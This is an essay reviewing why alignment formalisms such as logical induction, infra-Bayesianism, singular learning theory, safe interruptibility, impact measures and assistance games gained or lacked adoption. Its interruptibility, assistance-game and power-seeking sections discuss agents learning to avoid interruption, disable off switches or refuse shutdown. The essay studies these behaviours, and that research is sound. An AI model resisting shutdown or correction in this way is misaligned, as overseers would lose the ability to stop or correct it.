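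The full paper appeared as a preprint in September 2016, and MIRI's website still described it as a preprint in 2026. A shorter version appeared in 2017 at TARK, a specialist conference on rationality and knowledge. Theorists have kept using logical induction anyway. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a related theory of decision-making, in which an agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those that yield the promised rewards. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about mathematics, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) still cites it. Logical induction has therefore survived in research and vocabulary, but engineers don't run it.

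### Two grants from Open Philanthropy

Logical induction is a useful test of the backing explanation because Open Philanthropy funded its inventors and published its reasons. In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and wanted to grow. A further $1.5 million a year would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to judge, so it organised an unusually thorough review of five recent results from the agent foundations programme.

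Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in the review as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

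No outside academic reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano wrote reviews after hearing a presentation. The published verdict on MIRI's technical quality therefore rested mostly on earlier papers.

Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for a paper on computer systems that reason about their own proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that the research would help even if it succeeded, and they strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

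Open Philanthropy declined to fund the expansion but gave MIRI $500,000. It said it might be wrong about the research, and that MIRI had helped to identify the alignment problem when few others were working on it. It also wanted some researchers in the field to think differently from the rest. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning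 out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An expert's praise had brought in this money little more than a year after the paper appeared. Neither the praise nor the money led companies to use logical induction, which is evidence against the idea that a good formalism needs only recognition and a generous funder to be adopted.

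This evidence is limited, though, because the grant was for MIRI's work in general and nobody has published how much of it went to logical induction. The grant was also small by later standards, since Resolution's 2026 grant was more than forty times as large. But more money would have helped only if somebody had known what to spend it on. An engineer assigned to logical induction in 2017 would have had an algorithm too slow to run and no known approximation that kept its guarantees. Funding might have produced such an approximation, but only through a research breakthrough. The engineers who brought RLHF to language models, by contrast, already had a method that worked on smaller problems.

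### MIRI's reply

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed with many of the reviewers' criticisms in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Before the review, he had predicted a 20% chance that outside academics would rate one of the papers good and an 8% chance for another. He thought neither was very interesting alone. One described how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other described how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of a digit in π. The obvious methods for these two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction.

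If that account is right, the reviewers judged two preliminary steps and hardly saw the result. The enthusiastic review of 2017 supports Soares here.

One reviewer objected that algorithms of this kind take exponential time and would become unmanageable before they produced sensible probabilities. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that even a doubly exponential one was progress for its purposes because earlier theories of ideal reasoning were uncomputable. He hoped a correct theory of reasoning would make it easier to design AI systems whose thinking people could understand, just as probability theory already helps engineers design and analyse systems that learn from data.

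Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two judgments. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could do more to change which kind of AI people built first. An algorithm's running time doesn't settle either question. If he was right about both, logical induction could have been worth funding heavily even though nobody would ever run it.

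### Whether the advisers were judging a rival

Open Philanthropy was asking the four advisers to assess one approach when they were committed to another. In June 2016 they had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a research programme built around machine learning, and Christiano and Amodei would soon work on RLHF at OpenAI. One adviser, reviewing a MIRI paper, cited double Q-learning, a correction to a popular learning algorithm, as an example of what good research in the area should look like. Almost any work on the foundations of reasoning would fall short of that standard.

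But the reviews don't look like a simple defence of territory. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He had also collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy chose papers by newer staff partly to avoid that conflict of interest. The outside academics, who had much less at stake, were also mostly unimpressed, although Open Philanthropy consulted them about MIRI's progress and relied on the advisers to judge the work's relevance to AI risk. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more money despite its advisers' scepticism.

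The forecast has held up well in the first ten of its twenty years. Deep learning produces the most capable AI systems, and the companies that train them don't use logical induction. The advisers may have helped make the forecast come true, since they worked on deep learning themselves and Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. But their influence on Open Philanthropy probably made little difference, because an extra million dollars a year for MIRI would hardly have diverted the whole industry from neural networks. Their interests are a good reason to discount their opinion of what MIRI's research was worth, but a weaker reason to discount a forecast that has mostly been right so far.

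### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism has had much less money and fewer people. It starts from a weakness in Bayesian learning, which works best when one of the learner's hypotheses correctly describes the world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who try to learn each other's strategies from the same list of possibilities. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself. If it isn't, at least one player faces an opponent that none of their hypotheses describes. AI systems that deal with people and other AI systems will often be in this position.

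Vanessa Kosoy's solution is to let each hypothesis describe the world only in part. A hypothesis *h* assigns to each action *x* a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set, and the agent values the action by the worst of them:

$$\text{value of } x = \min_{p \,\in\, h(x)} \; \sum_{y} p(y)\, r(x,y)$$

Here *y* is a possible outcome, *p*(*y*) its probability and *r* the reward. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 30% and 90% of the time. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 30 cents to it, and the same bet on tails is worth 10 cents, so it would rather have a guaranteed 40 cents than either bet. A Bayesian who considered every bias in that range equally likely would value the bet on heads at 60 cents and choose it over the 40 cents.

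Statisticians and economists had used credal sets and worst-case choice for decades. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way of learning from observations that keeps the agent's choices consistent with its earlier plans. To see why this is hard, suppose an agent may be in a harsh world or a kind one. In either world, a signal has a 50% chance of appearing. If no signal appears, the agent receives nothing in the harsh world and $1 in the kind one. If the signal appears, the agent must choose between a safe action, which pays 40 cents in both worlds, and a risky one, which pays 80 cents in the harsh world and 10 cents in the kind one.

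Before the signal, the safe plan's worst case is 20 cents and the risky plan's is 40, both in the harsh world, so the agent should plan to take the risky action. But once the signal appears, an agent that forgets the other branch sees a worst case of 40 cents for the safe action and 10 for the risky one, and changes its mind. The infra-Bayesian rule still counts the 50 cents that the branch without a signal added to the kind world's average value. The kind world therefore still looks better than the harsh one, and the agent keeps to its plan.

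Few people have developed these ideas. Kosoy leads research at CORAL, a small group working on a mathematical theory of agents, and directs AI research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, while studying for a doctorate at the Technion. Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote up much of the early theory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher at CORAL, but the appeal raised nothing. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did fund Kosoy's project "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" through ALTER, as one of many theory projects in a larger programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the project as closed.

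Since 2024 Kosoy has presented the theory in a form more familiar to learning theorists. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In Kosoy's version an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from the credal set. If *V*\* is the best average reward that a learner could guarantee by knowing the true credal sets, then its regret over *T* rounds is

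$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) presented a learner whose regret grows only like √*T* for a large class of problems, so the bound on its average regret per round falls tenfold between ten thousand and a million rounds. The bound also grew with the square of the number of dimensions in the hypothesis space. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, reduced this to linear growth, as in the classical theory, which makes the bound about a hundred times smaller for a problem with 100 dimensions.

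Those papers didn't show that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it can, where each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every instance. They described their result as a small step, and it is a very small one for a theory meant to help with superintelligent systems, but it replaces a vague worry about computing time with a precise boundary.

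The first working infra-Bayesian learning agent came from a separate group, made up of fourteen participants in a mentoring programme and their mentor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes their agent, which keeps a small set of extreme cases, updates them by Kosoy and Appel's rule and chooses the action with the best worst case. The agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents in a test where it had no basis for assigning probabilities. It also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000 untouched.

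Aryal and colleagues presented the work at a workshop. They tested the agent only on problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, which are much simpler than the tasks of a language model that uses tools for hours. A company that wants protection against the worst case can also use robust reinforcement learning, which has had simpler methods since about 2005. As with the quantilizer, nobody has shown how to build infra-Bayesian learning into a large neural network.

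### Singular learning theory

Of these three cases, singular learning theory is the one that gained wider interest after long neglect. It concerns why neural networks do well on new data. Huge numbers of parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and many of them would do badly on new data. Sumio Watanabe's theory explains which settings dominate in Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings and gives more weight to those that fit.

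The important quantity is the share of settings whose loss is close to the minimum. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is *a*² + *b*², the only perfect setting is *a* = *b* = 0, and about 0.008% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the loss *a*²*b*² as an example of a singular model. Every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect for that loss, and about 5.6% of settings have a loss below 0.0001, roughly 700 times as many.

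Watanabe measured this room with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. The share of settings with a loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. In a regular statistical model with *d* parameters λ is *d*/2, but in a singular one it can be much smaller. Watanabe proved that a model's score on *n* training examples, where lower is better, is

$$\bar F_n = nS_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

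The first term is what a perfect model would score, and the last is a bounded remainder. The terms between them are the penalty for complexity, where *m* is a whole number that also depends on the geometry. For a million examples and the loss *a*² + *b*², the penalty is about 13.8. For *a*²*b*², where λ is 1/2 and *m* is 2, it is about 4.3. The expected error on new data is close to λ/*n*. A network with a billion parameters can therefore behave like a far simpler model, which the classical theory couldn't explain.

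Watanabe presented this mathematics at a mainstream conference, NIPS, as early as 1999. A textbook followed in 2009, and statisticians adopted one result, a criterion for comparing models called WAIC. Machine learning researchers mostly ignored the rest. The proofs use a deep theorem from algebraic geometry that few of them had studied. Neural networks were small and unfashionable in 1999, and nobody could calculate λ for a large one.

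The revival began with people who understood both fields. In 2020 Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and others at the University of Melbourne argued in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that deep learning needed Watanabe's theory. Murfet was an algebraic geometer. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and others connected the theory to alignment through developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Hoogland and Murfet helped found Timaeus the same year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the aims of developmental interpretability as identifying abrupt changes in a model's abilities and the stages that precede a particular mechanism.

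These researchers also had something to measure. The local learning coefficient describes the room around one particular trained network. To estimate it, a researcher adds noise to the network's parameters, lets them wander nearby and records how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\bigr)$$

Here *w*\* is the trained setting and *w* a nearby one. With a million examples, an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 724. A regular model with 100,000 parameters would give 50,000. Researchers can repeat the measurement throughout training and look for sudden changes. The estimate is approximate, but it works on networks people actually train, using the same chips and much of the same software as training.

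By 2026 the theory had spread well beyond its first advocates. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists it among the approaches to explaining how networks learn, and describes its goal as one shared by researchers who use quite different tools. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA, Amazon and Google, among others, which is an ordinary mix of funding for a computer science group at an American university.

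Large institutional backing came too late to have started this revival. Better explanations are timing and the work of making the theory accessible. Large networks were working well for reasons nobody understood, and chips had become fast enough for researchers to study them. Timing alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because many researchers had the same networks and chips and very few turned to Watanabe's work. Murfet and others also had to explain the theory and connect it to questions that alignment researchers were already asking.

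A translator alone wouldn't have been enough either. Appel wrote long introductions to infra-Bayesianism, and Levine explains logical induction to mathematicians clearly in a single paragraph. But singular learning theory's translators could also offer newcomers a number to measure on an existing network. This was one of the traits that helped the KL penalty, though singular learning theory acquired it more than twenty years after its invention. Someone judging the theory by its traits in 1999 might reasonably have called it unusable.

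The practical value of singular learning theory is still uncertain. Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, whereas companies train networks by gradient descent. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. So far the theory has helped researchers study networks, but it has no established role in training them.

### Money, second teams, venues and uses

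| Possible reason for disuse | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money | Doubtful after 2017 | Partly true | Doubtful |
| No engineers or second team | No engineers, a few outside theorists | True until 2026 | True for about 20 years |
| No mainstream venue | Largely true | True at first | False |
| No present use | True | True | True for training, false for research |

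Lack of money is the weakest explanation for which formalisms survived. Watanabe had no special funding for alignment, but university posts supported the work for two decades until others took an interest. This backing is cheap, but a small non-profit can't easily copy it because, unlike a professor, it has to persuade donors every year. Money probably mattered most for infra-Bayesianism. With another $100,000 or so a year, Kosoy could presumably have hired the third researcher, and the theory would have developed faster. It is much less clear that the theory would have come closer to being used, since the new researcher might just have proved more theorems.

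A more interesting explanation is that no second team worked on these formalisms. When only the inventors work on a formalism, its progress depends on their time, health and skill at explaining it. Another group will often notice which parts are needlessly difficult and write software that newcomers can use. The KL penalty had many such groups, and RLHF had at least a few. But researchers choose projects they expect to succeed, so the lack of a second team may mean only that competent people looked at a formalism and decided against it.

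Aryal's group, fourteen participants with one mentor, built a working infra-Bayesian agent six years after the theory first appeared, with money and logistical help from a mentoring programme. This was a small test of whether the theory was too difficult for outsiders or impossible to implement. Since they succeeded, at least part of the delay came from nobody having organised the attempt. A larger engineering effort might go further, and Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results don't rule that out. Training neural networks is NP-hard in the worst case too, yet gradient descent usually works. The backing explanation is most plausible here because no well-equipped team has tried to find an approximation.

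Logical induction offers less hope of that kind, because engineers would first need a version that reaches useful conclusions in a reasonable time, and software development alone cannot produce one. Other theorists were interested. Oesterheld and Conitzer, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on related problems with Abram Demski of MIRI, but they produced more theory.

Publication venues mattered less than one might expect. Singular learning theory was neglected even though Watanabe's work appeared at NIPS, and debate survived for years after appearing only as a preprint. A mainstream paper would probably have helped MIRI's reputation and might have made its work easier for Open Philanthropy to assess. But Soares saw the poor fit with academia as part of the reason for having a separate institute. MIRI deliberately chose problems that existing fields were unlikely to take up, so it could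 expect fewer readers.

The lack of a present use explains more. A company that trains a language model needs a reward, a way to adjust the parameters and some protection against a model that exploits mistakes in the reward. Logical induction supplies none of these. Infra-Bayesianism might help with the last, but only in a form that nobody has built. This explanation holds even if some companies judged the mathematics unfairly or never heard of it, because an engineer who had read and admired all of MIRI's papers would still have needed a training method from elsewhere.

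But uses can appear later. Levine describes programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Some can safely cooperate once they prove that the other program will too. A program that runs out of time before finding a proof needs a sensible probability instead, and logical induction defines what a good one would look like. If companies start deploying AI agents that negotiate this way, they will have a reason to look for a fast approximation of logical induction.

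## Well-backed formalisms that faded or stayed out of use

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism had no large laboratory behind them, so their disuse fits both the merit and the backing explanations. Formalisms that went unused despite strong support are harder to reconcile with the view that backing determines which ones survive. Alignment research has several, with support ranging from DeepMind's staff to £59 million of British public money.

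### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong start from a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, so it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, which earns it nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 a step on average, and a robot that learns from experience will come to prefer sorting. This bias is unintended, and in other settings it could lead a robot to learn to disable its off switch.

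Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. If π is the agent's usual policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π^INT is the policy it follows during an interruption, then after a history *h* it takes action *a* with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a|h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a|h)$$

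Here *I*(*h*) might be 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ_t is the probability that the agent then obeys. The agent is safely interruptible if θ_t can rise to 1 over time while π still converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again.

Whether a learner meets this standard depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forced that action, the poor result lowers Sarsa's estimates of the choices that led there. Suppose one choice gives a reward of 0.9 every time, while another gives 1 but leads to a state where a person may step in and cut the reward to 0. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, the first choice is worth 1.8 in total. The second is worth 2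 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. Sarsa therefore settles on the first choice, avoiding the state where it can be interrupted, and Q-learning settles on the second. To meet the standard, Sarsa only needs to update on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version for an idealised, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They offered it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But in that proof θ_t is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), so after a million steps the agent would still ignore the button about 7% of the time.

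Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, pointed out the more serious limit that the method changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. It does not protect against an agent that foresees a shutdown and realises that it must keep running to achieve its goal. The idealised agent avoids this problem because its inventors designed it to plan as if it would not be interrupted again. A capable system might notice that this assumption is false, and Yudkowsky doubted that the system would have any reason to keep the code that makes it plan this way.

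Besides its institutional support, the paper got an unusual amount of publicity for a theoretical result. MIRI (2016) welcomed it as a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them. Journalists were more excited. Myers (2016) covered it on the World Economic Forum's website in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, and TechRadar's *Don't panic* described a framework for stopping a robot army. ZME Science quoted Orseau's more modest view that "no system is ever going to be foolproof".

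DeepMind followed with an interruption test in its 2017 suite of small safety environments, and other researchers extended the definition to several agents that learn side by side. But Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly without first estimating the value of each action, could easily meet their standard. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, is one of these methods. The theorem thus covered learners that needed little or no change, but not the kind that companies soon used for language models. People also seldom interrupt a language model while it is training, so the bias in the warehouse example has had less chance to arise.

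The word "interruptibility" has outlasted the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes interruptibility one of its principles for AI agents, meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. It advises developers to put those controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. This is ordinary security engineering and doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) instead uses the term for whether a model still answers well when someone cuts its reasoning short or changes the problem partway through.

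### Impact measures

DeepMind also supported research on side effects. A robot that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase because nobody mentioned vases in its reward. An impact measure adds a general charge for changing the world, so that designers don't have to list everything they want left alone. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and others at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which charges an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

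$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\{R(s'_t,s) - R(s_t,s),\,0\}$$

The current state is *s*_t, and *s*′_t is the state that inaction would have produced. *R*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and falls towards 0 as *y* gets harder to reach from *x*. If the vase is intact in 50 of a world's 100 states, breaking it makes those 50 permanently unreachable and incurs a penalty of up to 0.5. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the agent can move it back.

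Most of the problems come from the choice of *s*′_t, the state used for comparison. If designers use the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, even by eating their lunch. If they use the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the rescue. Krakovna's team dealt with both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

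Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, developed a rival measure with colleagues, attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task and charges the agent for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

*Q*_i is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, or after doing nothing (∅). Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, while Turner's measure also penalizes gains, so it would penalize an agent that made itself much better at everything by seizing a power station. It also doesn't need a list of states. In 2020 Turner's group tested it in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many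 of the side effects.

Krakovna's team and Turner's both presented work on side effects at NeurIPS that year. Research on the topic then declined, and no company is known to have trained a language model with either team's measure. Both measures suit an agent that acts in a small world and has an obvious way of doing nothing. When a person asks a chatbot about chest pains, silence isn't a harmless baseline, and nobody can calculate which future states an answer makes unreachable.

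Christiano gives a more general reason in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He contrasts training on human evaluations with attempts to formally define ideas such as low impact. He thinks much of the older alignment work solved parts of problems that RLHF also solves, and that a lot of it was necessary only if RLHF required an impractical number of human judgments. People comparing two clips of a robot will usually prefer the one in which the vase survives, so a reward model can learn to score that outcome higher without any theory of impact. If this is right, impact measures faded mainly because RLHF was an easier way to get the same result. DeepMind had helped to develop both, so a difference in sponsors can't explain the outcome.

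The problem may become important again because AI agents now work on real computers and can delete files that nobody told them to protect. To prevent this, developers mostly rely on permissions and isolated test environments, which are cruder than an impact measure but much easier to install.

### Iterated amplification

OpenAI employed the main inventor of iterated amplification, and he intended to build it. If *H* is a person and *M*_k is the model after *k* rounds, then each round trains the next model to give directly the answers that *H* reaches with help from copies of *M*_k:

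$$M_{k+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}(H, M_k)$$

If *H* always splits a question in two, a model trained for ten rounds imitates the result of a tree with 1,024 simple questions at the bottom, though no person ever examines the whole tree.

One of the toy tasks in the 2018 experiments was to follow an item through many repetitions of the same shuffle. The system can find where the item ends up after 64 shuffles by solving two smaller problems, where it is after 32 and where another 32 would take it from there. The models learned all five tasks, at most modestly slower than with direct training on correct answers. But these tasks had exact rules for splitting a problem, which ordinary questions lack. Mistakes can also accumulate. If a final answer depends on 100 smaller ones, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them will be right only 37% of the time. Ought, a non-profit,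 spent several years testing whether people could solve hard problems when each person saw only a small part. It later turned to building a research assistant, Elicit.

According to Christiano, OpenAI's team followed its work on summaries by studying simple settings in which people needed AI systems to handle subtasks. In the 2021 project that resulted, a version of GPT-3 summarised sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, until it had a summary of the whole. The team trained it at each level with feedback from people who didn't have to read the entire book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the summaries six out of seven, roughly the average for a summary written by a person.

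Christiano had already left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike had taken over the team. Iterated amplification lost its main advocate around the time language models became good enough to try it on. Stronger models also reduced the need for it. Within three years of the book project, several companies had models that could read a whole novel at once, so summarizing one no longer required dividing it up.

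Part of the idea became part of the wider study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan calls this "amplified oversight" and counts debate as an example. Developers also train reasoning models on answers that earlier versions reached with extra computation, which looks like the same loop without the person. However, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had used such a loop in 2017, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Christiano's paper influenced this training.

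### Assistance games

An assistance game consists of states, actions for a human and a robot, and a reward *R* that depends on a quantity θ known only to the human. Both players try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where γ makes later rewards count for less. The human has a reason to teach as well as to act. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors, gives an example in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet wants paperclips and staples, and a paperclip and a staple together are worth $1 to her, but her robot doesn't know how the dollar divides between them. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

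Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to Harriet. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04, because one of each is worth only $1. But the robot would then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth $46.80. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50. She gives up 4 cents on her own items, and the robot's output is worth $3.20 more to her. At the game's equilibrium, she makes two paperclips only if each is worth more than about 55.4 cents to her, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. A method that assumed people always do what is best for them at the moment would miss this signal.

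Assistance games had excellent academic backing. Besides the NIPS paper, they had a research centre at Berkeley, which Russell founded in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Yet laboratories use them only in the loose sense that RLHF is a very narrow assistance game. A full version has to consider many possible goals, predict how a person with each goal would behave, and plan actions that serve the person while learning more about what they want. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot in an assistance game may refuse to shut down if its designers have given it a mistaken model of the possible rewards.

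The calculation became more manageable in 2025, when Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Anca Dragan, introduced AssistanceZero. They tested it in a version of Minecraft, a block-building game. A person starts on a house, and an assistant that hasn't seen the design tries to help. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, too many to consider one by one. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, then searches through possible futures as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess. It outperformed assistants trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by imitation, and human players needed fewer actions to finish a house with its help.

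This suggests that bad timing was part of the problem. The game-playing methods behind AssistanceZero hardly existed in 2016, and it took a university team nine years to get even as far as Minecraft. But a Minecraft house has a definite design, and the assistant can learn what counts as success by playing many simulated games. People who ask a chatbot for advice about a divorce have nothing so definite in mind, and nobody can simulate them accurately.

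Dragan, who co-wrote the original paper, joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. The safety plan that DeepMind published a year later relies more on amplified oversight than on assistance games. A year is a short time, but DeepMind seems unlikely to have overlooked the idea, which suggests that assistance games lacked more than an influential supporter inside a large laboratory.

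### The power-seeking theorems

Turner's work on impact measures led to a related question, which was whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli answered it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, presented at NeurIPS in 2021. They define the power of a state *s* as the average, over a distribution *D* of reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

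$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\bigr]$$

*V*\* is the best total reward available from *s*, and the factor in front rescales the result to a single step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and only the long run matters, a state that leads to one lasting outcome has power 0.5, while a state that lets the agent choose among three has power 0.75.

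The main theorem is about how many reward functions make one action better than another. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so a far-sighted agent does best by avoiding shutdown in the other 18. The theorem covers any environment with suitable symmetries, in which one action keeps open at least as many options as another.

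The mathematics is sound, and it formalizes an argument that Omohundro made informally in 2008. Later papers, including Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann's overview of alignment and deep learning, cite it to support the claim that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power.

Turner himself came to doubt what the theorem implies for real systems. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training seldom produces an optimal policy. From 2022 he also argued that rewards shape a network's habits during training without necessarily becoming something the network tries to maximise. He later wrote on the Alignment Forum that he fantasised about retracting the NeurIPS paper. He still endorsed its sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and requires only that changes to a system's parameters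 could redirect it towards many different outcomes. Krakovna and János Kramár moved closer to real systems in 2023 by studying conditions under which trained agents would probably avoid shutdown.

So a prestigious venue can help a result spread even when its author doubts its relevance. Reviewers at NeurIPS could check the proof, and nobody has found it wrong, so the conference has no reason to remove the paper. Turner expressed his doubts in forum posts and comments that many people who cite the paper have probably never read. But the conference's prestige led only to citations and further research. It could not have put the theorem into a training system, because the theorem describes a danger and gives engineers nothing to run.

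### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the British programme through which ARIA funded Kosoy's project, had much more money than any of the projects above. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that the usual ways of checking a model couldn't give enough assurance. If a developer tries 10,000 random prompts from some collection and sees no failures, the failure rate on that collection is probably below 0.03%. The test says little about prompts outside the collection, which clever users will find. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee for every starting condition *C* in a possibly infinite family *I*:

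$$\forall C \in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p$$

A "gatekeeper" would provide it. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, along with a definition of harm. One example rule was that the AI controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been safe if it had done nothing. Another AI system would search for a proof that a controller met the rule, and the controller would go into use only after a small, trustworthy program had checked the proof.

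Dalrymple's most ambitious aim was a political one, to persuade the world's governments and companies to use advanced AI only inside such systems until they had made rogue AI an acceptable risk. A simplified model of their incentives suggested that they might agree if this took less than 15 years and the safe systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

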